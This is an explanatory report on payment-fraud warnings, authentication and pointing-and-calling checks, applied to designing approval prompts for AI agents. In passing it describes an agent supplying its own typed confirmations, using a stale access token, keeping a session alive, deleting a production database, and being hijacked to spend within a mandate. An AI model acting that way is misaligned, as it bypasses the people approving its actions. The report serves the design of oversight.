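The experiment also measured how often people continue despite a warning. The fraudster was paid by 22% of participants using the ordinary app, although 89% of everyone using it later said they had read the text and warnings. Even if everyone who hadn't read them paid, about half of those who paid would still be people who said they had, so missing the warning doesn't explain why that half paid.

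The messages about losses cut fraudulent payments by eight percentage points when the fraud came first, four points when it came second and not at all when it came third. Because the researchers randomized the order, this is cleaner evidence of an effect fading with repetition than the drop in refusals during Anthropic's sessions. Chance could still just about explain the gap between the first and third payments, and three payments is a short test of habituation.

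Targeted warnings with buttons were still effective at the third payment. When the fraud was the first payment, 27% of people using the ordinary app paid the fraudster, compared with 5% of those shown the warnings and buttons. When it was the third, the shares were 18% and 1%. Akesson and colleagues describe the effect as growing, from an 81% reduction to a 94% reduction. In percentage points it shrank slightly, from 22 to 17, because people using the ordinary app had also become more careful by the third payment.

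It is surprising that a cancel button helps people who have misjudged a seller, because it gives them no information about whether the seller is real. People with the ordinary app could cancel too, and 83% of them agreed that it was easy. The most likely explanation is that many of those who paid already had doubts, and the buttons gave them a convenient way to act on those doubts. Akesson and colleagues had expected the buttons to help people who distrusted the request but felt unable to stop partway through.

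If that is right, buttons will help less when the victim has no doubts. Participants knew from the instructions that some payments might not be legitimate, and each fraudulent request contained clues that it was fake. Nobody was on the phone urging them to hurry, because the researchers chose scams they could reproduce online. The messages about losses also had almost no effect on responses to the fake tax bill. Akesson and colleagues suggest that fear of legal trouble may outweigh fear of losing money.

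The simulated bank was also better at spotting fraud than a real one. Some participants with targeted warnings had an "accurate" version that classified every payment correctly, and others had a version that flagged some genuine payments as risky. Neither version seems to have missed a fraudulent payment. Real screening software misses some, and the customers making those payments get no targeted warning. The 81% is therefore better evidence that warning design matters than that a real bank would achieve the same result.

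The buttons could be useful for agents' approval prompts. An approver who feels uneasy about a command but can't say why has to choose between allowing it and blocking the agent's work. A third button, such as "hold this until I've checked", would let the approver act on the doubt without justifying a refusal. It would suit the database deletion better than most actions, since deleting old data can nearly always wait.

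### The genuine payments that people abandoned

The buttons also put people off genuine payments, cutting the share completed from 57% to 43% with ordinary warnings and from 65% to 50% with targeted ones. Targeting the warnings recovered about half of that loss, so the buttons and targeted warnings together left the share only seven points below its level in the ordinary app. Akesson and colleagues regard seven points as an upper bound on the harm to genuine payments because participants knew to expect some fraud.

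How many genuine payments a bank loses for each fraud it stops depends on how common fraud is among the payments that get the new screens:

genuine payments lost per fraud stopped = genuine payments for each fraudulent one × (fall in genuine payments ÷ fall in fraudulent payments)

With targeted warnings and buttons, the last term is 7 ÷ 18, or about 0.4. Participants had two genuine requests for every fraudulent one, so they abandoned about 0.8 genuine payments for each fraud they avoided. If a bank's software flagged 20 genuine payments for every fraudulent one, customers who behaved the same way would abandon about eight genuine payments for each fraud they avoided.

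Fraud accounts for only about £116 in every £1 million sent over Faster Payments, so a bank has to choose carefully which payments to interrupt. Interrupting genuine payments should do less harm than this figure suggests, because customers usually know the person they are paying, such as their builder, and a delayed payment often goes through the next day. Even losing a genuine payment is usually an inconvenience, while a payment to a fraudster can cost someone their savings.

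In the experiment, participants aged 65 and over were 23 percentage points less likely to complete a genuine payment than those aged 18 to 24, after adjustment for gender, income and the version of the app, but only three points less likely to complete a fraudulent one. Some banks aim their friction at older customers, and one firm told Frontier Economics that it concentrated on elderly people with large balances and little technical knowledge, to avoid burdening everyone else. That makes sense for a bank that wants to prevent the largest losses, but the experiment suggests that many older customers already turn down genuine payments.

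### Making the bank pay

Until October 2024, whether a victim got their money back depended heavily on their bank. Many large banks had signed a voluntary code in 2019 and refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, compared with 17% at most other firms. The bank that received the stolen money generally paid nothing, even if it had opened the criminal's account.

The PSR's refund rule took effect on 7 October 2024. The main terms are:

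- The victim's bank must refund an eligible victim within five business days, or within 35 if it needs more information.
- The receiving bank pays half.
- The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the victim's bank may deduct up to £100.
- The rule doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or, in most cases, transfers between a person's own accounts.

The rule therefore doesn't cover a victim who moves money to a crypto exchange and then sends it to a fraudster, even though the scam may be identical to one it covers.

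Frontier Economics compared monthly losses in the rule's first year with those between April and December 2023, before firms knew the final rules. It used data from firms that carry 95% of Faster Payments transactions and adjusted for the usual summer peak. Losses were about 21% lower, or £73 million a year. They also fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent, so the drop didn't come from people making fewer payments.

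The number of fraudulent transactions fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, then rose again in the spring and summer of 2025 because of scams involving smaller sums. There is some evidence that fraudsters were getting victims to make several small payments instead of one large one. Frontier Economics doesn't attribute this to any particular control, but it is what one would expect if fraudsters had learned that banks question large payments.

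Banks refunded 65% of losses, up from 54%, but their total refund bill didn't change because there was less fraud. Refunding a larger share cost them an extra £39 million a year, and they saved the same amount because they no longer had to refund 54% of the £73 million in prevented fraud.

Some people feared that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless and so undo some of the benefit of the warnings. Frontier Economics found no sign of this, but only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the refund rule existed. This low awareness at least partly explains the finding, which is therefore weak evidence of how people would behave if they all knew about the rule.

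### Two sets of figures for 2025

UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association, published annual figures on 12 June 2026, less than three weeks before the evaluation appeared. They show that these scams increased in 2025. Both sets of figures can be correct, because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it on the day the victim paid.

If someone sends money to a fake investment firm in June 2024, realises it was a scam in November 2025 and has the claim settled the next month, UK Finance adds the loss to its 2025 total, although the payment was made before the refund rule began. Frontier Economics would date the loss to June 2024 but leave it out of its comparison, because it counts only losses that victims reported within six months. It needed that cutoff because victims of the most recent scams had had less time to notice them.

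Investment scams can take 18 months on average to report, according to a firm that represents victims. When Frontier Economics arranged its data by the date of the claim and both sides excluded investment scams, the two sets of figures broadly agreed. The fall reported in the evaluation is therefore credible for scams that victims notice quickly, but nobody yet knows whether investment scams fell. Investment scams also cause some of the largest losses per victim, and a payer who believes in an investment for a year is unlikely to have had doubts that would lead them to press a cancel button.

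### Why friction can't take all the credit

The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group and relied on the pattern of the fall in fraud and on interviews. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size, which had the most to lose from liability, cut it by between 52% and 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%, and some didn't cut it at all. This is consistent with liability having worked, but firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to move back towards the average anyway.

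Interviews support the theory too. One firm said that the prospect of paying refunds had led to a review by its chief executive, and that the rule was the main reason for its investment. Its losses were about 50% below its forecast. But its programme included new detection models, payment holds, clearer name-check messages, warning screens and closer monitoring of incoming money, so we can't tell from its result which of them worked.

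Many of these measures add no friction for an honest payer. The most common changes firms reported were better transaction monitoring and new software from outside suppliers. Monitoring can lead to a warning or a hold, but a receiving bank can also use it to find and freeze a mule account, which protects the victim even if they still believe the fraudster. Getting receiving banks to look for these accounts is probably the most important effect of splitting the cost, because they had little financial reason to do so before the rule.

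Other things changed at about the same time. The legal power to hold payments for longer arrived three weeks after the refund rule, and more firms joined the name check in the same month. Firms also told Frontier Economics that they wanted to keep customers' trust and had to respond to increasingly sophisticated scams. But online payments and fraudsters' use of AI were growing, so fraud might have risen without the rule, in which case the 21% understates its effect.

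Some of the fraud probably moved elsewhere. After several stable years, losses to scams in which victims sent money abroad, which the refund rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the whole £39 million increase were displaced fraud, it would offset more than half of the £73 million fall. Losses through crypto exchanges also grew, from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but they had been climbing since early 2023, and the evaluation's main count already includes many of them.

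Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year more on prevention and administration because of the rule and the PSR's publication of fraud data. Subtracting that from the £73 million leaves a benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics then added £18 million for scams that victims hadn't yet reported and subtracted the £39 million of foreign losses, which gave a range from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the true balance is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. None of these totals includes the cost of delaying genuine payments.

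### When ignoring a warning costs the refund

A warning can also affect who bears the loss. Under the consumer standard of caution, a bank may refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent in one of four ways:

1. They disregarded a clear warning, or another intervention by the bank, that indicated the payment was probably a scam.
2. They didn't report the scam promptly once they knew of it, or reported it more than 13 months after the last payment.
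3. They didn't answer the bank's reasonable requests for information.
4. They refused to let the bank report the scam to the police, or to report it themselves when asked.

A general fraud message shown on every transfer shouldn't be enough, because the warning has to concern the specific payment. The bank also can't use the exception if the customer was vulnerable and this materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

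The standard gives banks a reason to make warnings specific, which the research on fading also supports. But it might lead a cautious bank to show more warnings, as evidence in case a customer claims a refund. The extra warnings would protect the bank but teach customers to tap past them. The experiment also complicates the idea that ignoring a warning is careless, since many people who paid the fraudster may have read the warnings first.

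Banks have so far used the exception to reject only about 3% of claims by value, and some told Frontier Economics that it was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been incautious. But use varied between firms. One rejected more than a quarter of its claims under the exception, while others never used it. Firms also varied in the share of claimants they judged vulnerable, from 2% to 38%. Two customers who ignored the same warning could easily get different decisions from different banks.

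Overall refund rates after the rule ranged from 21% of losses at one firm to 94% at another. Firms differ in how they record claims and in how many scams fall outside the rule, which explains some of the range. Which?, a consumer organisation, publishes annual articles that rank banks by how much they refund. These articles attract far more readers than its similar pieces, but Frontier Economics found no clear sign that customers left the low-ranked banks.

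### What the extra checks cost other customers

Nobody knows how many honest customers the new checks delayed, because firms gave Frontier Economics no comparable figures on how often they held payments, how long the payments took or how many of the held payments were genuine. The banks therefore haven't published enough to compare customers' delays with the fraud prevented, as a hospital can compare seconds of doctors' time with errors prevented.

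The interviews suggest that customers do face friction, mainly on certain payments. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before" and called this a nuisance for customers. Others described asking extra questions about crypto purchases, foreign transfers and large payments to new recipients. Some limited how much customers could send to those destinations, which is closer to a hard stop than a warning. A firm that held more payments after the rule said it later resolved holds faster and stopped fewer genuine payments as it adjusted its controls.

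Customers don't seem to have minded much. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, reported relatively few complaints about delays, and some customers who had complained about an intervention later thanked their bank for it. The number of Faster Payments transactions grew by 12% in the first year. Businesses have more to lose, because a held payment can leave staff without their wages or make a property sale fall through.

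Liability can also push firms to refuse customers. If a bank can't tell a mule account from an honest one, it is cheaper to close both. Frontier Economics thinks this risk is limited, but one consumer organisation described a victim whose account was frozen when she could barely leave home and depended on online banking. Similarly, if companies that sell agents had to pay for the damage their agents cause, they would have a reason to build better controls, but they might also block any action they couldn't easily assess.

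The checks are hardest to apply when another company's app starts the payment, which is known as open banking. One firm said its controls could not be as strong there because it couldn't see some of the signs that normally reveal a scam. If an agent paid bills through such an app, the bank would miss the same signs, and its warning would probably not reach the approver who had seen the invoice.

Other banks put customers through many steps. One provider counted between six and 16 screens in some open banking payments. When one bank began asking customers to use a card reader for their first open banking payment to a merchant, the share of payments completed fell by about 10 percentage points.

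## Re-authentication before payment: strong customer authentication in Europe

The card reader that one British bank required is a form of step-up authentication, a fresh proof of identity that European law makes the default for electronic payments. Banks must report fraud separately for payments with and without it, so there is far more data on this safeguard than on typed confirmations or second approvers.

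The EU's revised Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the technical standards for it. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* explains that the payer must supply independent proofs from at least two of three categories: something they know, such as a password; something they hold, such as a phone; and something that is part of them, such as a fingerprint.

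### One card payment

Suppose a customer buys a coat for €140 from an online shop. The payment could go like this:

1. The customer enters the card details. The shop's payment provider sends them, with the price, to the bank that issued the card.
2. The provider or the bank decides whether the payment qualifies for an exemption. If it does, the payment can go ahead without any further step.
3. Otherwise the bank sends a notification to the customer's phone, showing the shop's name and €140.
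4. The customer approves with a fingerprint. The registered phone is the thing they hold, and the fingerprint is part of their body.
5. The bank receives a code that is valid only for €140 and only for that shop, and releases the payment.

A thief who has only the card number cannot get past the third step. The code in the fifth step protects against tampering. If malware changes the payee or raises the price to €1,400, the code no longer matches. Regulators call this dynamic linking, and it applies to remote payments.

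The exemptions cover contactless payments in shops, small online payments, unattended terminals such as toll gates, recurring payments, and payments to recipients the customer has listed as trusted. A provider with a low fraud rate can also skip the check for online payments of up to €500 that its own analysis rates as low-risk. A provider that uses an exemption must bear the loss if the payment was unauthorised.

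These exemptions remove most of the friction from everyday spending. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, strong authentication covered 64% of the value of electronic card payments in 2024 but only 40% of their number, largely because people tap their cards for small purchases.

### Fraud with and without the check

The report, published in December 2025, covers payments in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Payment fraud there totalled €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17% from 2023, or about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Credit transfers accounted for €2.5 billion of this and cards for €1.3 billion.

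Within the EEA, card payments made without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those made with it. When the shop's payment provider was outside the EEA, where the law may not require the check, the fraud rate without it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments. For credit transfers, the fraud rate was higher among payments that had passed the check.

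The reversal is a good reason not to read any of these ratios as the effect of authentication. Payments were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Banks tend to ask for authentication when a transfer is large or risky, and exempt transfers include those between a customer's own accounts, which give a fraudster little to steal. The liability rule also gives a provider that must pay for unauthorised payments a reason to exempt only payments it trusts. This sorting makes strong authentication look less effective than it is.

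Other differences between payments exaggerate the effect of authentication. Criminals look for payments that skip the check, so without exemptions some of the fraud among exempt payments would have happened elsewhere. Card fraud was also about 17 times higher, relative to spending, when the payee was outside the EEA than when it was in the customer's own country. But even authenticated payments had much higher fraud rates when they left the EEA, so something besides authentication must explain part of the gap.

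Online card payments had 13 times the fraud rate of those made in person, and the comparison of cards with and without authentication puts the two together. The fraud rates for online card payments that skipped the check are more informative:

| Why the online card payment skipped strong authentication | Fraud per €100,000 paid, second half of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Payee on the customer's trusted list | €20 |
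| Secure corporate payment system | €20 |
| Provider's analysis rated it low-risk | €80 |
| Small amount | €110 |
| Merchant took the payment under an earlier mandate | €120 |
| Recurring payment | €130 |
| Other, mostly reported as outside the rule | €160 |

The joint report compares such rates with the average for all card payments, about €33 per €100,000, and suggests that fraudsters may be targeting the exemptions. But that average includes payments in shops. The average for online card payments alone was €91 per €100,000, so the online payments that providers rated as low-risk had slightly less fraud than average, even without authentication. The "other" row deserves more suspicion, because it covers about a quarter of the online card payments that skipped authentication. The two authorities say this share is high enough to justify investigating whether firms are applying the rule correctly.

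*The security of retail payment instruments* (Cologgi, 2023), a Bank of Italy study, used a statistical model of data collected over time. It estimates that strong authentication cuts the risk of fraud by 60% for online card payments and by 80% for electronic money payments. A 60% cut means that fraud would be two and a half times as common without the check, which is close to the joint report's ratios for cards. The study also found that exempt payments were relatively safe. It is better evidence than a raw comparison of the two groups, though it isn't an experiment either. Strong authentication seems likely to cut card fraud by roughly half or more.

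### Customers who don't finish paying

The effect of authentication on sales is harder to establish because nearly every published failure rate comes from a company or trade body with an interest in the answer. *Innovation in customer authentication methods, card-based internet payments and user experience* (Ardizzi, 2017), a paper for a central bank conference, noted that very few empirical studies had measured this effect for online sales.

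| Source of the figure | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard data, early 2021 | Card payments that failed when the bank asked for authentication | About 22% in browsers, up to 53% in apps |
| CMSPI, a payments consultancy, August 2021 | Estimated failure rate | 26% |
| Forter, which sells fraud prevention, eight months after full enforcement | UK payments with authentication that customers did not complete | 21% |
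| Stripe, a payment company | Requests for authentication that end in abandonment | 20% |

The Mastercard figures are probably the closest to neutral, since a card network handles payments for many banks and shops. But they date from early in enforcement, and EMA (2022), a trade association for electronic money firms, quoted them in a submission arguing for more flexible rules. Forter's breakdown, reported in The Paypers' *PSD2 in the UK*, is more useful for designers. Customers abandoned 8% of payments, entered the wrong details in 11%, and met a technical fault in 2%. Some of the people who entered wrong details may have been thieves, in which case the check worked. Stripe's *Boost conversion with authentication optimisations* is marketing for a product meant to reduce the problem it describes.

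CMSPI calculated that the failure rate of strong customer authentication would put €82 billion of sales a year at risk, more than 40 times the value of fraud in 2018, according to The Paypers' *CMSPI releases SCA economic impact assessment August 2021 analysis*. The comparison overstates the check's cost, because many customers who give up try again with another card or buy the same thing elsewhere, and a lost sale costs a shop only its profit margin.

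Even so, the check interrupts many customers for each fraud it stops. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 online card payments would be fraudulent without the check. A 60% cut would stop six of them. If 8% of customers abandoned their payments, shops would lose about 800 genuine ones, or more than 130 for each fraud stopped. The inputs come from different countries and years, and the result is an upper estimate because some of those customers would have left anyway. It still shows why regulators exempted so many payments. A fraudulent card payment is worth only about €100 on average, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026).

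### The right person can still be wrong

Strong authentication shows who approved a payment but not whether approving it was wise, so British banks needed other measures against scams. In the EEA too, deceiving the payer accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, up from 65% in 2023. More recent euro area figures fit this pattern, with the value of fraudulent credit transfers rising by around 15% in the second half of 2025 while card fraud fell slightly, according to the Cyprus Mail.

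The distinction between authenticating and authorising a payment can determine who bears the loss from fraud. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, compared with 38% for cards. The joint report suggests that some banks may treat every authenticated payment as authorised by the customer, and it notes that legal opinion has moved away from assuming this automatically.

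### How often to ask

Asking an agent's user to log in before every action can weaken the check. *Session Management*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidelines federal agencies follow, advises against constant login requests because they often create incentives for workarounds, such as software that stores the user's PIN and enters it for them. The login then no longer shows that a person meant to log in, or when they last did so.

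NIST instead sets limits on how long a session can last. These limits, in NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, depend on how much confidence the system needs in the user's identity:

| Confidence needed | Log in again after | Log in again after inactivity of |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30 days | No limit required |
| High | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Very high | 12 hours | 15 minutes |

The limits for very high confidence are close to mandatory, while the others are recommendations. An older version of NIST's advice, reproduced in OpenID Foundation Japan's *Authenticator Assurance Levels*, required users at the "high" level to log in every 12 hours and after 30 minutes of inactivity. NIST has since doubled both limits.

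NIST warns that frequent logins can lead to workarounds, but it gives no measurements of whether they also teach people to comply without looking. The experiments on repeated dialogs make this likely. The habit may be more dangerous with logins than with ordinary prompts, because someone who enters a password whenever prompted may also enter it into a criminal's fake login box.

Timed logins also serve a different purpose from step-up authentication. A session limit is meant to confirm that the user is still at the computer, and it doesn't show whether they want a particular database deleted. An agent can even defeat the inactivity limit by accident, because activity resets the clock. If it works in its user's logged-in browser, its clicks could keep the session open for hours after the user has gone home.

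Some banks make strong customer authentication easier by reusing the password from the login, so a customer who is already logged in needs only one more proof to make a payment (Debono, 2026, *EBA Q&A Clarifies Strong Customer Authentication Requirements In Open Banking Solutions*). Customers who paid through another company's app had to complete the whole process twice, and those companies complained. A system for approving agents' actions could copy the shorter process by asking for a fingerprint only at the moment of deletion.

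### Asking the user while the agent waits

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room in Lyon for no more than €200, and the agent finds one for €184. The agent submits the payment and waits for the user to approve it. The bank sends a notification to the user's phone with the hotel's name and the amount, which it takes from the payment, not the agent's description. The user approves with a fingerprint, and the phone returns a code for that payment directly to the bank. The agent learns only whether the payment went through. If the user doesn't answer in time, the request expires.

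This solves a problem with typed confirmations, which an agent can supply itself. It also addresses a weakness of access tokens like the one the PocketOS agent found. A token may remain valid long after the user has left, so NIST warns services not to treat it as a sign that the user is present. A hosting company could use the same exchange for deletions, with the phone showing the name of the production database instead of the name of a hotel.

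The protection depends on the agent having no access to the phone or its codes. A developer could undo it by saving the secret that generates the codes in a file in the project, perhaps to let a script run overnight.

The notification also shows very little, so the hotel's name and €184 may look right even if the agent has booked the wrong dates. Dynamic linking was designed for a customer who had just chosen the purchase and needed only to check that nobody had altered it, whereas an agent's user may be seeing the purchase for the first time.

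### Mandates signed in advance

The Solicitors Journal points out that requiring fresh approval for every purchase also removes much of the reason to use an agent. The alternative is a mandate, an instruction that the user authenticates once and the agent relies on later. For example, a mandate might allow one payment of up to €200 to a hotel in Lyon before Friday. A digital signature lets the shop and the bank check that nobody has changed the terms.

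| What happens | Fresh approval on the phone | Mandate signed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The room costs €210 | The user sees the price but may approve it out of habit | The payment system refuses it |
| The agent books the wrong dates for €184 | The user may not notice, because the notification shows only the hotel and the amount | The payment goes through unless the system can check the dates |
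| The user is asleep | The booking waits and may be lost | The booking goes ahead |
| An attacker takes control of the agent | Each payment still needs the user | The attacker can spend up to the limit on payees the mandate allows |

A mandate blocks any payment outside its limit. But the user agrees to it before there is a purchase to inspect, so a vague mandate can authorise one that they would have refused on sight. Mandates can be combined with phone approval, so that the agent can pay without asking within the mandate and the user must approve anything else on their phone.

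Existing payments give some evidence on advance consent, although a person or a merchant started them, not an agent. Online card payments that merchants took under an earlier mandate had more fraud than the average online card payment (€120 against €91 per €100,000). Payments to payees on a customer's trusted list had very little fraud when made by card, but credit transfers to them had the highest fraud rate of any exemption, about four times the average for all transfers. Customers need strong authentication only when they add a payee to the list, so if a criminal gets an account onto it, later payments to that account can pass without another check. Adding a new payee to an agent's mandate therefore deserves at least as much friction as a large payment.

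### European rules and card networks in late 2026

PSD2 was written for customers who make payments themselves. The Solicitors Journal suggests several ways an agent's payments might comply with existing rules. The user could authenticate when setting up the agent, the agent could use a token based on that authentication, or the user could put certain shops on the trusted list. It adds that, to be sufficient, any of these arrangements would have to meet the requirements in substance as well as form. This is difficult for an open mandate, because the user signs it before there is an exact amount or payee to link a code to.

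The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026, but the text isn't law yet. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, examines whether an agent could avoid strong authentication by having its purchases treated as merchant-initiated transactions (MITs), such as a subscription that a company collects each month. Berryman, who writes about payment authentication from inside the industry, concludes that it could not, because a customer who tells an agent to buy something has triggered the payment. Berryman adds that an MIT requires the customer to give a mandate to the merchant, whereas a customer using an agent usually gives the mandate to the agent.

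On this practitioner's reading, a customer could still give a standing mandate directly to a shop, with strong authentication when they set it up online. A shop could not avoid the rule by labelling an agent's purchase as merchant-initiated, because the label is only the sender's claim. Courts and regulators may read the final text differently, but this interpretation suggests that shopping agents in Europe will need a fresh approval for many purchases unless another exemption applies.

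EMVCo, the body that manages the technical specifications for card payments, has asked for comments on a draft framework for payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework aims to let shops, banks and card networks see what the customer authorised the agent to do, information they don't routinely share today. A bank could then check a €210 charge against the customer's €200 limit, which it cannot do if it receives only a card number and a price.

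WE BUILD, a group of nearly 200 organisations testing the EU's digital identity wallets, proposes using the wallets to verify the link between an agent and its user. The group wants pilots before any new regulation, according to Biometric Update's *EU can rein in AI agents with EUDI Wallets and business wallets*.

Agents are already buying things. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that Visa announced live transactions by agents in July and that Meta put the average purchase through its Muse agent at more than $200. A person might approve a few purchases of that size a week on their phone without starting to approve them automatically. An agent that makes dozens of tiny payments an hour would need a mandate, since nobody could usefully approve each one.

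It is less clear who should bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing under a valid mandate. The Solicitors Journal says there is no specific guidance on liability for agents' payments. A bank might argue that by authenticating the mandate, the customer authorised every purchase made under it. That argument would be weaker if the bank could see that a purchase broke the mandate's terms and still allowed it.

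## Pointing-and-calling and read-back: confirmation that makes people look

A fingerprint on a phone proves who approved a payment, but not that they read the price. Railways and airlines use confirmations that are harder to give without paying attention. A Japanese train driver points at a signal and says aloud what it shows, and a pilot repeats an instruction to the air traffic controller who gave it. Both have to say what they are confirming, which a confirm button doesn't require.

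### How Japanese staff point and call

Drivers and boilermen on Japan's steam locomotives called out signals to each other in the early 1900s, and they began pointing a few decades later. The railways turned the habit into an official procedure, which factories, building sites and energy companies then adopted. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare teaches this basic form in a handbook for care staff:

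1. Look at the thing you are checking.
2. Stretch out your right arm, point at it with your index finger and say its name.
3. Raise your hand to your ear while you consider whether the thing really is as it should be.
4. Swing your hand down towards it and say "yoshi", which means "good".

When a speed limit of 65 begins in 500 metres, a train driver points at the sign and says, "Limit 65 Distance 500," according to IEEE EMBS, a society of biomedical engineers. Drivers hear their own words, which gives them another chance to notice a mistake. A supervisor can also see and hear the check, which isn't possible when a driver reads the sign silently.

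*Effect of finger pointing on eye movement* (Haga, 2007) summarises four common explanations of why pointing-and-calling might prevent errors. Pointing directs attention to the object. Using the eyes, ears, mouth and muscles together makes the check more reliable. Moving and speaking keep a worker alert. The pause between seeing something and reacting to it prevents hasty responses. Only the pause had any experimental support at the time, so Haga tested whether pointing directs the eyes.

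Haga tracked the gaze of 20 students as a shape appeared briefly to one side of a screen, followed by a second shape in the middle. The students clicked if the two matched. Half, chosen at random, had to point at every shape. Their gaze reached the first shape in 95.7% of trials, compared with 75.2% for the students who didn't point, and stayed there longer.

Both groups answered almost every question correctly, as Haga expected, because the task was easy enough to do without looking straight at the first shape. Haga had also put a small gap in the last triangle and expected more of the students who pointed to notice it. Three of those ten did, compared with two of the other ten. Pointing got people to look in the right place, but the experiment gave no clear sign that it helped them notice something unexpected.

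### Where the 85% comes from

Articles often claim that pointing-and-calling cuts errors by about 85%. The figure comes from a 1994 experiment at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, which Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto (1996) published as *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of "finger-pointing and call"*. They based the experiment on a 1965 test, which Shinohara, Naito and colleagues (2013) describe in *The effects of "finger pointing and calling" on cognitive control processes*. In that test, people had to respond to one of five visual signals that appeared in random order. Before responding, they pointed and called, only pointed, only called or did neither.

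The ministry's handbook gives these rates for the 1994 experiment:

| What people did before pressing | Wrong presses | Fall compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.38% | – |
| Called | 1.0% | 58% |
| Pointed | 0.75% | 68% |
| Pointed and called | 0.38% | 84% |

Pointing and calling seem to help in partly separate ways. Calling alone left 42% of the errors and pointing alone left 32%, so doing both would leave about 13% if their effects were independent, and the measured figure was 16%. IEEE EMBS repeats the highest and lowest rates but gives neither the number of participants nor an uncertainty range, so its readers can't tell how precise those rates are.

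People have since stretched the result beyond pressing buttons. *Through the Motions*, an article from the design podcast 99% Invisible, quotes the claim that the technique "reduces workplace errors by up to 85 percent". Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare uses the same chart in a leaflet telling employers that mistakes fall to about a sixth.

The experiment is reasonable evidence that pointing and calling prevents slips when somebody has to match a response to a signal. It is weak evidence about workplace errors in general, because participants only had to press the matching button, which didn't test their judgment. Someone who has learned the wrong rule would point at the right signal, call its state correctly and then do the wrong thing.

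The error rate without any check was also high, at about one wrong press in 42. If a trained operator presses the wrong button once in 10,000 times, the same proportional cut would prevent only about eight errors in 100,000 presses. Participants pointed and called because researchers had asked them to, and only for the length of an experiment, while a driver has to keep doing it for years.

### Later experiments

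Shinohara and colleagues tested whether pointing and calling helps people choose between responses. Twenty people judged pairs of digits by one of three rules, indicated by a cue just before each pair. When the rule kept changing, people answered faster if they had pointed at the cue and called it out. They were no more accurate, but only 2.5% of all answers were wrong, which left little room for improvement. The pointing took place before the digits appeared, so the faster answers don't mean the whole procedure saves time.

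Another experiment suggests that the benefit of pointing depends on the task. When 16 people searched for a drug name among four, pointing reduced errors only if the list contained a single similar name. In a paper on pointing-and-calling and memory, *指差呼称が記憶成績に及ぼす効果*, Takahashi and Haga noted that industrial plants also use the procedure when staff read a work instruction, before they turn to the machine, and that earlier experiments had not shown it helps there.

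That gap matters for approvals because a developer often reads an agent's request in one window and then checks the target in another. If saying the name aloud helped the developer remember it, that check would be more useful. Saying it aloud wouldn't help much if the prompt and the answer were on the same screen.

In an IEEE EMBS study, researchers measured blood flow in the brains of five people using a driving simulator, and found that brain activity rose most when they both pointed and called. This fits the explanation about alertness, but the researchers did not measure mistakes. Imagining pointing and calling raised activity in the front of the brain about as much as doing it, but raised activity in the visual area less.

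### What happens at work

There is much less evidence from real workplaces. Sudo and Kiyohara (2020), in *Correlation between "Pointing and Calling" method in manufacturing and degree of fatigue*, observe that earlier tests of the method's effectiveness used displays or mock tasks. They ran a trial at a pharmaceutical factory in Fukushima, where workers already pointed and called when weighing ingredients or reading meters. Thirty workers did this as usual for ten days, then three times as often for another ten.

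Workers rated themselves slightly more tired when they did three times as many checks. On a 100-point scale, mental fatigue rose by 3.9 points, eye fatigue by 2.9 and arm fatigue by 2.4. The workers always did the extra checks second, so the order may have affected their ratings.

Nobody made a recorded error in either period, so the trial can't show whether the extra checks helped. The site reports about 17 accidents, incidents and near misses a year. At that rate, with about 240 working days in a year, about half of all ten-day periods would have none. Sudo and Kiyohara conclude that when a factory adds a new check, it should consider dropping a less important one.

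Workers can also stop pointing and calling while the rules still require it. For a master's thesis, *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について*, Hamaguchi (2021) watched workers at one building site in Osaka from 9:30 a.m. to 3 p.m. They carried out 70 tasks that called for pointing-and-calling, and Hamaguchi did not see it in any of them. The method can't cut errors by 84% at a site where nobody uses it. Hamaguchi proposed that supervisors praise workers who did it and reprimand those who didn't.

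Shigemori, Sato and Masuda (2012), in *Experience-based PC Learning System for Human Error Prevention by Point-and-Call Checks*, describe software meant to persuade railway staff of the value of pointing-and-calling by letting them experience each supposed benefit through a short task. After using it, train crews were more convinced that the method was effective. The researchers measured the crews' opinions, but not their errors or how often they later used the method.

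New York's subway adopted a version of pointing-and-calling in 1996, after train doors had opened in tunnels. Each station platform has a black-and-white striped board that faces the conductor's window only if the whole train is alongside the platform. The conductor must point at the board before opening the doors. Nippon.com's *Pointing and Calling* reports noticeable success in reducing errors but gives no figures.

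The New York board can reveal an error that a spoken "good" would miss. If the train has stopped short, the conductor looks for the board and sees a wall, whereas a worker can say "good" to a valve in any position. Designers of approval prompts can do the same by asking for an answer that would be different if the action were wrong.

### Read-back between pilots and controllers

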